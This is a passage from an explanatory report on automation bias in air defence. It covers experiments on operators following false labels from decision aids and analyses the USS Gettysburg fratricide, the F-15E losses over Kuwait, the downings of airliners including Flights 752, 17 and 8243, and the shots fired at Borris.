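The pilots did worst, so professional training does not explain this pattern. The order of events may explain some of it. The cadets and the public had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, and only those who then abandoned a correct answer counted as biased. The students and pilots saw the machine's message first and had other work to do at the same time. A Patriot operator is in much the same position, because the symbol is usually the first thing he learns about a track.

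### What a human check is worth

Suppose an aid examines 1,000 friendly aircraft and labels 20 of them hostile. Operators who catch 90% of these errors leave two aircraft wrongly labelled, while those who catch 50% leave ten. The aid is 98% accurate in both cases, but five times as many friendly aircraft are in danger with the second group. The aid's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how safely the aid and its operators work together.

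Now suppose engineers improve the aid so that it mislabels only ten aircraft. If operators still catch 90% of the errors, one remains. But if they grow used to the aid being right and catch only half, five remain, more than the two they missed with the poorer aid. They must catch 80% to do as well as before. This loss of vigilance is plausible. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

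Adding a second operator may help less than it seems. Two people who each independently catch half of the original 20 errors would miss five between them. If the second person relies on the first, or looks at the same misleading symbol, close to ten errors remain.

An operator can also achieve a high catch rate by ignoring the aid. Suppose one real attacker arrives among the 1,000 friendly aircraft and the aid labels it correctly. The operator now sees 21 hostile labels, 20 of them false. If he rejects them all, he catches every error but misses the attack. Researchers who count only responses to false advice therefore cannot tell a careful checker from someone who ignores the aid. The cadets changed their answers less often than the public whatever advice they received, so stubbornness may account for part of their good result.

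### What makes people check more or less

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands found that telling people how reliable an aid is can help. Vague descriptions have less effect. In the nine-country survey, people were only about 1.7 percentage points more likely to accept AI advice when researchers described the algorithm as extensively tested rather than still under test. The description had a larger effect on cadets, who switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as tested.

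An operator who knows that 2% of labels are wrong still does not know which ones. A display of the machine's confidence in each label could help him decide which to check in the limited time he has. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots who used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and half saw its confidence updated continually. The pilots who saw the updates stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a first response that was not working. Such a display helps only if the machine tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down met the stored criteria for a missile, so a confidence score based on those criteria might well have been high.

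Explanations carry a similar risk. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the best designs make people engage with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort to understand can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. An explanation also adds no evidence if it only restates the data behind the label, such as the missing IFF reply that the computer had already counted against the Tornado.

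Time pressure probably increases reliance, but the aircraft experiments cannot show by how much. Participants switched about three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time but also hid more of the aircraft and always came last.

The effort of disagreeing also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. The task was clerical and no lives depended on it, but an air defence operator who rejects a label also makes work for himself, because he has to find out what the track is.

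### Remedies that failed, or half worked

Skitka's report describes a test of two remedies, adding a second person and telling people to check. In the test, 144 students worked alone or in pairs on the simulated flight task. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Some were ordered to verify every instruction, and others also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

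Neither the second person nor the prompt made a significant difference to either kind of error. People often make less effort when they share a task, and here the partner also had multiplication problems to solve. Students who were taught about the errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six false instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. The teaching did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed, a result that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report in the published article.

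Students ordered to verify followed an average of 3.31 false instructions, compared with 3.84 among students not given the order. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 32 crews in each group, the margin of error was nearly one instruction either way. The order may have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

Experiencing failures had almost the opposite effect. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automatic alarm and fault diagnosis system. Some had training sessions in which the alarm failed to sound, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had experienced the failures later missed fewer unannounced faults, but they were just as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. People seem to learn to distrust the particular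 function they have seen fail. Patriot trainees who practise with missing tracks may therefore be no better at rejecting a false missile symbol, and would need to practise with false symbols too.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, though the student experiments suggest that the right training can reduce part of it.

Making people answerable for their decisions has had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they reanalysed the data, and it may simply mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments.

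### From the laboratory to a real crew

There are reasons to expect real crews to do better than these participants, who were students earning course credit and had much less reason to double-check a gauge. Real crews know their equipment, can ask other people, and know that someone may die if they are wrong.

Other differences put the crew at a disadvantage. Skitka's students had a set of instruments that they knew to be perfect, whereas an air defence crew has to check a doubtful label against evidence that is often doubtful too. The students also met a failure in about one of every eight events. If a real system mislabels one track in several thousand, an operator may serve for months without seeing an error. Wickens and colleagues therefore studied the first failure after a long run of correct performance, which is closer to what a crew faces. An average over six false instructions does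 not show how people respond to the first, which may be the only one a crew encounters.

The experiments are good evidence that people will act on a false cue even when they have the means to refute it in front of them. They do not show how often the crew of a Patriot battery or an Aegis cruiser would catch a wrong identification, so none of the figures from 8% to nearly 100% should go into a safety calculation for either.

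A commander could measure how often his own crews catch false labels by inserting some into simulator exercises, along with enough real attackers to penalise anyone who rejects every label. Twenty false labels would give a rough estimate. If a crew caught 18 of them, its true rate would probably lie between 68% and 99%, which rules out a crew that catches only half. Distinguishing a rate of 90% from one of 80% would take about 100 false labels. The commander would have to spread them over many hours of ordinary traffic, because a crew that expects a false label in every session will check more carefully than it does on a normal watch.

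## Why did USS Gettysburg fire on aircraft from its own strike group?

Unlike participants in the automation bias experiments, who were given a wrong label, the watch team on the cruiser USS Gettysburg had no label when it mistook two American fighters for cruise missiles. Late on 21 December 2024 (22 December in the Red Sea), the ship shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet and narrowly missed a second. Both jets came from the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which Gettysburg was there to protect. The two people in the first jet ejected and survived.

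The Navy released its 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025, with many passages blacked out. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes it at length, as does *Anatomy of a Fratricide* by Shukla (2026), an Indian Air Force officer. Shukla gets the release date wrong, but his chronology largely agrees with the press accounts.

### The night of 21 December

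Truman's strike group (the carrier and its escorts) had entered the Red Sea on 14 December to fight Yemen's Houthi movement, which was attacking merchant shipping. Gettysburg arrived four days later and took charge of the group's air and missile defence. An air warfare commander on the carrier controlled the fighters.

On 21 December the group launched its first strike on Houthi positions. According to Shukla, the strike aircraft took off at 18:17 UTC and reported at 20:03 that they had released their weapons. The Houthis responded with anti-ship cruise missiles and attack drones, earlier than Gettysburg's crew had expected. Commanders kept some of the strike aircraft in the air as extra fighters and tankers. Ships were still firing at incoming missiles at 21:09. By 21:51 all the strike aircraft had landed, but two fighter patrols, some tankers and an E-2D radar aircraft stayed in the air.

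At 23:23 Gettysburg's crew detected two contacts approaching the ship. A minute later they announced by radio that they were engaging, and fired an SM-2 air defence missile at the first contact in what they believed was self-defence. They fired at the second about 40 seconds later. Air Force Times puts the shots slightly later, at 23:25 and 23:26. On either account, the crew had only a minute or two to identify the first contact.

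The first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft, was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its crew saw the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone, until the missile turned towards them. The second jet was 5 nautical miles behind, at 5,000 feet. Its pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

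Even without IFF, speed and height should have raised doubts that the contact was a missile. A subsonic anti-ship missile usually skims the sea at 500 knots or more. A contact descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots near a carrier looks like a jet about to land. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that "multiple data points" should have shown the aircraft to be friendly.

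### Faults that the watch team did not know about

Gettysburg's IFF had been unreliable for weeks. In the week before the shooting, the watch officer's log recorded an average of 11 faults a day in Mode 5, the encrypted mode that should have marked the jets as friendly. According to investigators quoted by TWZ, the display sometimes showed old IFF data or no Mode 5 data, and the system sometimes did not match IFF data to tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network through which ships and aircraft pool their radar measurements.

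In the five hours before Gettysburg fired, the IFF failed five times and had to be reset, so some people on board knew about the problem. Nobody reported it to the strike group, although the group's standing orders required every American ship to have fully working IFF. The watch in the CIC changed while the jets were on their way back, and according to The Washington Times the new operators did not know about the failures. The two jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts.

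Link 16 should have provided a second way to recognise the jets. Air Force Times reports that it was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00. The outage ended more than two hours before the shots, so it cannot by itself explain why the jets had no friendly label. But the link had also been dropping out briefly and often, and the investigators listed a separate fault in the position reports that aircraft send over it. They concluded that the crew had acted on an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

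The ship's radar coverage was also reduced until shortly before the engagements because its helicopter was landing. The E-2D overhead was having trouble with its radar too. These gaps may have mattered because a track's history helps to identify it. An operator who has watched a contact leave its patrol area, meet another aircraft and turn for the carrier has good reason to think it is a friendly jet. If the same contact first appears when the radar returns to full coverage, the operator sees only a nearby object heading inbound, as a missile would.

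ComNavOps (2025), an anonymous naval blogger, summarises an interview with Kevin Eyer, a retired captain of an Aegis cruiser. Eyer claimed that the IFF had identified the aircraft as friendly before the helicopter landed but failed when the crew queried it again afterwards. He also claimed that an electronic warfare operator had labelled the aircraft friendly, that a software bug known since 2023 had lost the label, and that nobody had taken in the operator's spoken report. If he was right, the crew had the correct identification and lost it. But he spoke months before the Navy published its findings and did not claim official knowledge of them.

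### What a missing reply tells the crew

A ship may get no IFF reply because the contact is a missile, a friendly aircraft's transponder has failed, or the ship's own equipment has lost the reply. The display can look the same in all three cases. A crew that trusts its equipment will attribute the missing reply to the contact.

To see how large the mistake can be, suppose that 5 of every 100 contacts approaching the ship are missiles and the rest are friendly aircraft. Suppose also that the ship's IFF, when working, gets no reply from 1% of friendly aircraft.

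| State of the ship's IFF | Missiles with no reply | Friendly aircraft with no reply | Chance that a silent contact is a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 5 | 0.95 | 84% |
| Broken a tenth of the time, and nobody knows when | 5 | 10.4 | 33% |
| Broken now | 5 | 95 | 5% |

If the crew thinks a broken IFF is working, they will believe a contact that doesn't reply is very probably a missile, when it is almost certainly a friend. If they know it is broken, they can ignore the missing reply and look at other evidence.

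The error gets worse when several contacts are silent. If the ship's equipment is working, two friendly transponders would both fail only about once in 10,000 times, so two silent contacts look very much like an attack. But a fault in the ship can make every friendly aircraft appear silent at once, and then the second missing reply is no further evidence of an attack.

The long Link 16 outage was less dangerous in this respect because Gettysburg's crew noticed it and reported it at 18:15. A crew that knows its link is down can ask the carrier by voice which aircraft are flying. It can also test its IFF by querying an aircraft it has already identified, such as its own helicopter. If that aircraft also appears silent, the ship's equipment is more likely to be at fault. An intermittent fault could still return a minute after a successful test, so the crew would have to repeat the test often.

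The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had no such test, because the fault was most likely in the aircraft. In the Gettysburg incident, the ship's own log contained the evidence of the fault.

### The aircraft that the crew thought had landed

Observers on Gettysburg believed that the carrier had recovered all its aircraft, according to Air Force Times. They may have believed this because all the *strike* aircraft had landed an hour and a half earlier. This belief was probably at least as harmful as the IFF fault. An officer who thinks no friendly jets are in the air has in effect removed the 95 friendly aircraft from the example above. He would conclude that any fast contact still coming in was hostile, and he would not expect it to reply.

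Because of poor planning, the crew had little information that could correct this belief. Members of the carrier's air wing could not recall anyone from the air and missile defence staff attending the rehearsal for the strike. Shukla reports that Gettysburg's crew had only a couple of printed slides from the briefing. The slides did not include the plan for the defensive fighters, the zones in which ships and fighters might both engage, or the ranges at which one would hand a target to the other.

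The ship's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that he was surprised when strike aircraft were reassigned as extra defensive fighters. He had called his superiors to express concern. He therefore knew the plan had changed and had reason to check which aircraft were still flying. As the aircraft returned, some messages went unacknowledged, and the carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information. Business Insider also reports that people seemed unsure whether the Houthi attack was over.

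### Why nobody stopped the second shot

The strike group used command by negation, under which a subordinate commander may act unless a superior objects. When Gettysburg announced that it was engaging, other commanders had a chance to stop it. But silence counts as consent under this arrangement, and a subordinate cannot tell whether a silent superior agrees, has not heard the announcement, or has not realised what the target is.

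The carrier's approach controllers had just been talking to the first jet, so they knew what it was. At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the group had been treating as a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, did not give an order to stop for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. TWZ reports that people on Gettysburg did not hear, or ignored, calls to cease fire.

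Investigators found that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot. They also concluded that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. This is convincing for the hours before the shooting, when anyone could have asked which aircraft were still flying, but less so for the second missile. Someone would have had about 40 seconds between launches to recognise the mistake, get through on a busy circuit and persuade the cruiser's crew. The silence that followed is harder to excuse, because the ship was also tracking a third friendly aircraft.

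Gettysburg's crew did not warn their own helicopter either. It was approaching the deck when the ship launched the first missile, and the flash overwhelmed the aircrew's night-vision goggles. Gettysburg's crew waved the helicopter off but did not order it clear of the area, and they fired the second missile while it was still close by.

### How much of the blame belongs to the captain?

The investigators blamed the captain most heavily. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that he had low situational awareness and that his team was unable to help him regain it. They also wrote that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, and that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the shooting.

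The investigators judged the captain's decision against all the information available to him. This is a demanding standard because information can be available on a ship without reaching its captain. He had perhaps two minutes to decide, his watch team did not know its IFF was faulty, and the contacts were labelled unknown, so many captains might have fired. The investigators' case is stronger for the preceding days, because they found that he could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and the crew's proficiency. The log showed 11 IFF faults a day, and he could have made sure that every new watch was told about them and that nobody treated a missing reply as a sign of attack.

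He had less control over the time his ship spent with the group. Gettysburg operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. Over the first three months of the deployment, the cruiser was with the group on 23% of the days when the carrier flew aircraft. One strike group official told investigators that their joint training at sea had lasted just two days, which left no time to repeat anything that went wrong. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame, writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk".

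Shukla puts more weight on the division of authority between the cruiser and the carrier. He argues that one commander should control both the airspace and its defence. The split probably made it harder for Gettysburg's crew to know which aircraft were in the air. But Shukla is also arguing against proposals to divide control of the airspace in India, so the case suits a position his own service has reason to favour.

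The software faults weaken the case for blaming this crew. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and that the Navy had found it "across the board". Gettysburg's Aegis system was among the most modern in service, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, so old, neglected electronics are an unlikely explanation. Getting IFF identifications to the right displays had been difficult for years. In 2014, DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, described new software that would let systems share Mode 5 identifications over Link 16, with improvements planned for both Aegis and Patriot.

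But the fault was found across the fleet, so it cannot fully explain why one ship shot down a friendly aircraft. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, and none of the others is known to have done so. A German warship fired at an American Reaper drone in February 2024, but its missiles missed because of a technical malfunction. The fault probably became so dangerous on Gettysburg because the new watch did not know about it and the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. A single incident is not enough to show how much each factor contributed.

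The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives a narrower explanation. It attributes the incident to too little integrated training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup", which means speaking up firmly enough to stop a mistake. It does not mention the IFF or Link 16 faults, so someone who read only the summary would think the crew had misused working equipment. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that the investigators also found that people relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This is automation bias, but more warnings against it would have done little for operators who had not heard that the technology was failing.

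### Repairs and redactions

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies, including the IFF fault. The officer who described the work said the Navy was "on a path" to clear the backlog of software problems, which suggests it had not finished. The Navy had also started 15 training initiatives and set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to bring lessons from such incidents into future training. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending it to dozens of units. A senior official admitted he could not say with full confidence that the Navy had dealt with everything that might go wrong.

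The spending figure and the number of initiatives are weak evidence of whether the repairs worked. The number of IFF faults per day on repaired ships would be more useful, because it could be compared with Gettysburg's 11.

The public version of the report omits the names of those responsible, any punishments and many of the conclusions. Breaking Defense describes it as the most heavily redacted of the four investigations into Truman's deployment. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, an official said the Navy's measures ranged from making people requalify for their watch stations to procedures under military law. He also said he felt no obligation to publish the results. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, so his departure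 does not show whether the Navy punished him.

The Navy had also been slow to disclose the near miss. Its first account mentioned one jet. The Maritime Executive reports that the second became known when an unnamed source told Fox about it. Aircrew accounts later appeared on social media. The investigators found that the crews were upset because they saw no accountability and no action to prevent another incident.

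### The F-15Es over Kuwait

Fifteen months after the Gettysburg incident, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during combat with Iran, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). This happened at about 07:00 Kuwait time on 2 March, the third day of the war. All six crew members ejected and survived.

The official statement did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or from an aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the incident who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (Rogoway, 2026) relays a report that a single Hornet shot down all three F-15Es. Air Data News notes that neither CENTCOM nor Kuwait's defence ministry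 had confirmed which aircraft or weapon was responsible.

In June, Iranian state television interviewed three men who claimed to have caused the confusion by flying two F-5 fighters into Kuwait to attack an American base. Binnie (2026) reports in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* that they dated the mission to the second day of the war, which was the day before the losses in local time. The men had an obvious interest in taking credit, but CENTCOM had also mentioned attacks by Iranian aircraft. Neither the United States nor Kuwait appears to have published final findings by early October 2026.

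In both incidents, the defenders had recently been under attack. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before the F-15Es went down. But nobody has established publicly whether the F-15Es' IFF was on, so there is no basis yet for blaming another silent failure. If a fighter pilot did fire, he may have had an option that Gettysburg's crew lacked, which was to go and look at the aircraft. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this is the next step when an aircraft gives no friendly reply. Looking does not always help. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots made a visual pass over two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in Iraq, mistook them for Soviet-designed Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board.

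## Why do forces on land still mistake airliners for threats?

Even fully working equipment on USS Gettysburg could not have confirmed an airliner as a friend, because airliners carry neither encrypted IFF nor Link 16. But civil air traffic controllers usually know which airliner is where. They have its flight plan and radar track, and its transponder sends them a code and an altitude. Most airliners also broadcast their identity and position about once a second by ADS-B, which anyone can pick up with a cheap receiver. Together these sources make up the civil air picture. Missiles fired from the ground have brought down at least three airliners since 2014, killing 512 people, and there is no sign that any of the crews who fired could see the civil air picture.

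### Flight 752 leaves Tehran

At about 02:00 on 8 January 2020, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for a drone strike that had killed General Qassem Soleimani. Iranian commanders expected a counter-attack, so they put their air defences on the highest alert and stationed missile launchers around Tehran. One of these was the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps's SA-15, also called Tor-M1, a vehicle with its own radar and short-range missiles. Tehran's international airport stayed open, and at 06:12 Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off with 176 people on board.

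A forensic team with access to classified intelligence wrote the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021). The report's timeline of the next six minutes relies largely on Iran's reports.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:12 | The aircraft takes off |
| 06:13:56 | The launcher's operator detects it and classes it as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | According to Iran, he reports it to a coordination centre, but the message does not get through |
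| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The cockpit voice recorder picks up a detonation |
| 06:15:09 | He fires the second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The aircraft hits the ground |

If these times are right, the operator fired 43 seconds after detecting the aircraft and spent 20 of those seconds waiting for an answer. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said the operator had 10 seconds to decide. Hajizadeh also said that the air defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night and had warned every unit. The United States did not counter-attack, so these warnings were false, but they had led the operator to expect cruise missiles.

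Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft. Iran's final accident report, in March 2021, described four failures: the launcher was misaligned, the operator's message did not reach the coordination centre, the operator mistook the airliner for a threat, and he fired without the required approval. According to an earlier Iranian report quoted by the German broadcaster DW, the misalignment "initiated a hazard chain".

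### How the airliner seemed to come from Iraq

A launcher's radar measures the angle between a target and the front of the vehicle. To display a compass direction, the computer has to add the direction in which the vehicle is pointing:

direction of target = direction of vehicle + angle measured by the radar

If the computer has the vehicle's direction wrong, it rotates the whole picture by the same amount. Iran's investigators first put the error at 107 degrees and later at 105. Binnie's *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* describes an Iranian map that gives the airliner a false bearing of 56 degrees. This makes sense as the airliner's apparent heading, because subtracting 107 from 56 gives 309 degrees, or north-west, the direction in which the aircraft was climbing. The table uses a round figure for the aircraft's position.

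| | In reality | On the operator's display |
|---|---|---|
| Position, seen from the launcher | South-east (135°), towards the airport | South-west (242°), towards Iraq |
| Direction of flight | North-west (309°) | North-east (56°) |
| Range, height and speed | Correct | Correct |

The alignment error rotated the operator's picture around the launcher, which changed the aircraft's apparent direction but not its range. The aircraft was south-east of the launcher and flying north-west, so it really was coming closer. With the right alignment, the operator would have seen an approaching aircraft that had just come from a busy airport. Instead, he saw it coming from the direction in which he expected an American attack.

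The misalignment did not affect the rest of the evidence. The aircraft was climbing steadily, whereas a cruise missile usually flies low and level. Canada's experts thought an SA-15 in good condition should let its operator tell a cruise missile from a large airliner, and that the misalignment alone should not have led to a launch. But the operator had started with the wrong template and gave himself less than a minute to notice that the aircraft did not fit it.

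### What Canada's forensic team disputed

The Canadian team accepted that the launcher was probably misaligned, but doubted Iran's explanation that the error arose when the crew moved it 100 metres at 04:54. According to the *Operator Action #1* section of the team's report, crews normally power down an SA-15 before moving it by trailer. It can then lose its orientation, and the operator has to realign it. But the launcher would probably have driven 100 metres under its own power, which does not normally require realignment.

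Iran also claimed that the launcher then stayed on standby, probably with its radar off, until 06:07. Four airliners left the airport between 05:00 and 05:39. If the radar was on during that time, the operator would have seen all four coming from the wrong direction. Iran's rules required him to ask his superiors about such contacts, and they should have realised that a series of airliners was appearing in the wrong place. If the launcher was on standby, as Iran claimed, Flight 752 was the first departure it could have detected, which explains why nobody found the error and also clears the operator's superiors.

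The team found it hard to believe that a unit on the highest alert had switched off its radar for over an hour. That is a strong objection, but the team's own version does not explain why an operator who had watched four similar aircraft would fire only at the fifth. His superiors may have identified the others for him before his link failed, but neither government has published evidence of this.

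The team could not confirm that the operator ever tried to report the contact. According to *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, which reproduces the report's findings on command and control, a communications breakdown should have affected other launchers too, and Iran has not claimed that it did. The team found no evidence of jamming but thought an overloaded network or overloaded staff might explain a communications failure.

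Canada was seeking reparations from Iran, and outsiders cannot check the classified material behind the team's conclusions. But some of its findings favoured Iran. The team found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, and nothing to contradict the claim that the operator fired without approval. Its main complaint, that Iran had blamed one man for the failures of a whole system, is convincing even on Iran's own timeline. At 05:52 the airport's controllers asked for military clearance for Flight 752. The request reached a civil-military coordination centre at 05:54, and a minute later the pilots had permission to start up. Military staff therefore knew about the flight 17 minutes before it took off, but Iran has offered no evidence that anyone told the launcher's crew.

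### Flight 17 and a launcher on its own

The people who fired on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 were probably even more isolated. On 17 July 2014, a Buk missile destroyed the aircraft over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Police and prosecutors from five countries, led by the Netherlands, traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade and the launch site to farmland held by Russian-backed separatists.

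A Buk battalion normally includes a search radar that scans the whole sky, a command post that combines the tracks and assigns targets, and several launch vehicles. Each launch vehicle also has its own radar, so it can keep fighting if it loses the rest of the battalion. A crew working alone can see a contact's range, direction, height and speed, but only within the sector its radar covers. An airliner cannot answer the crew's military IFF query, and the crew cannot see its flight number, its civil transponder code or the other traffic on its airway. They may also have watched it only briefly.

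Flight 17 was cruising steadily at 33,000 feet, so anyone who knew that airliners crossed the region at that height had reason to suspect it was one. But a military transport jet can fly the same way, and Ukraine had lost a transport aircraft to a missile three days earlier. Soon after the crash, social media accounts linked to the separatists claimed that their side had shot down another transport. These claims suggest a mistake, though the people who posted them may not have spoken to the launcher's crew. A Dutch court's later reading of the evidence also pointed to a mistake. When the international investigation team suspended its work in 2023, it had not established who operated the launcher or why they fired.

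### Flight 8243 and the defence of Grozny

Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 was damaged on 25 December 2024 while approaching Grozny, in southern Russia. The pilots got the Embraer 190 across the Caspian Sea, but the damage led to a crash 3 kilometres from Aktau in Kazakhstan that killed 38 of the 67 people on board.

*Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, describes preliminary findings that a Russian Pantsir-S air defence system struck the AZAL airliner. Electronic warfare had also reportedly cut off the plane's communications and made it disappear from radar. Report's *Kazakhstan continues probe into AZAL crash near Aktau* (2026) is more cautious, mentioning only possible "external physical and technical interference" near Grozny.

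Russia acknowledged its role gradually. Three days after the crash, President Vladimir Putin apologised that the incident had happened in Russian airspace and said that air defences had been fighting off Ukrainian drones, but he did not say that they had hit the airliner. In October 2025 he told Azerbaijan's president that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the airliner. The two governments agreed on compensation in April 2026. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, has since said that all questions about the crash are settled, according to *Лавров*, a report by Радио Азаттык, Radio Liberty's Kazakh service.

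A diplomatic settlement does not establish what the crew saw. Kazakhstan leads the technical investigation, with Russia and Azerbaijan taking part. According to The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* (2026), Kazakhstan released an interim report on 29 December 2025 and had received all the expert assessments by March. The deputy prime minister in charge promised a step-by-step account within months, but the final report does not appear to have been published by early October 2026. Even that report may contain little about why the crew fired, because Russia would have to supply the launcher's recordings and the crew's statements.

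The reported electronic warfare also matters because jamming can remove or falsify the signal that would have marked an aircraft as civil. Defenders often jam satellite navigation to throw drones off course, and airliners use the same satellites to determine the positions they broadcast.

### The shots at Borris

Soldiers without a missile system can make the same kind of mistake. On the evening of 28 September 2025, Danish soldiers guarding Ukrainian trainees at Borris, in western Jutland, fired 43 shots at what they thought was a drone. Less than a week earlier, reports of unknown drones had disrupted Copenhagen Airport, and the soldiers' own unit had reported drones over the camp.

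In November 2025 the army said the shots were fired at 20:20, more than ten minutes after a Norwegian airliner had passed overhead. The Danish broadcaster TV2 later found witnesses who had heard the shots before then. According to sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026), flight data showed the airliner, a Widerøe Dash 8, directly above the camp between 20:06 and 20:07. At 20:09 a resident messaged that soldiers had just shot at a plane.

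On 1 October 2026 the army revised its estimate of when the shots were fired to between 20:06 and 20:08. It based the new estimate on a soldier's video from 20:06 and a phone call at 20:07:57, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026). The army had reached the same estimate before its November report and has not explained why it changed that estimate. Swissinfo's *Las Fuerzas Armadas danesas admiten fallos en un informe sobre incursiones* quotes the army's admission that it could not rule out that shots were fired while a civil aircraft was passing.

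The army still says that the soldiers fired at drones, in a completely different direction from the airliner. It adds that their ammunition could reach a height of about 1,900 metres, while the aircraft came no closer than about 2,700 metres. Sources disagree about whether it was flying at 2,100 or 2,800 metres, but it was out of reach at either height. These figures are good evidence that the soldiers could not have hit the airliner, but they don't show whether the soldiers were aiming at it.

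The soldiers estimated the object's height at 150 to 200 metres. Judging the distance of lights in a dark sky is very hard without knowing how far apart they are. A Dash 8's wings span about 28 metres, so from 2,800 metres away its lights look as far apart as those of a two-metre drone at 200 metres. According to MTV Uutiset's *DR*, documents seen by another Danish broadcaster describe the supposed drone as a fixed-wing, propeller-driven aircraft with white, red and green lights, a description that also fits the airliner.

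A drone may still have been there. Omni's *Danska drönarlarm varken bekräftade eller avfärdade* reports that Danish police found no unambiguous evidence of drones in late September 2025, but could not dismiss every sighting or radar echo. For the army's account to be true, a drone with similar lights must have appeared within a minute or two of the airliner. The airliner is therefore the simpler explanation, although the soldiers' statements about the direction of fire count against it.

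### Was the missing civil picture the cause?

In all four cases, somebody outside the firing unit knew that an airliner was there.

| Case | Who knew about the airliner | What the people who fired had | Does the gap explain the shots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 752 | Civil controllers and a military coordination centre | A rotated radar picture and, by Iran's account, no answer from superiors | Largely, although correct alignment might also have prevented them |
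| Flight 17 | Civil controllers | Probably one launcher's radar | Probably, but nobody has established what the crew believed |
| Flight 8243 | Civil controllers | Unknown | It fits, but there is no public evidence from the crew |
| Borris | Civil controllers and anyone with a flight-tracking website | Apparently their own eyes | Yes if they fired at the airliner, no if they fired at a drone |

Missing civil flight data cannot fully explain these four cases. Many air defence crews work without it and never fire on an airliner, while the crew of USS Vincennes had a timetable of civil flights on board and still shot down Iran Air 655. In all four cases, the people who fired were also expecting an attack. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of that expectation from the effect of the missing data, but the two probably work together. A crew that expects an attack needs strong evidence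 to change its mind, and the civil air picture is often the only source of that evidence.

### Giving crews the civil data

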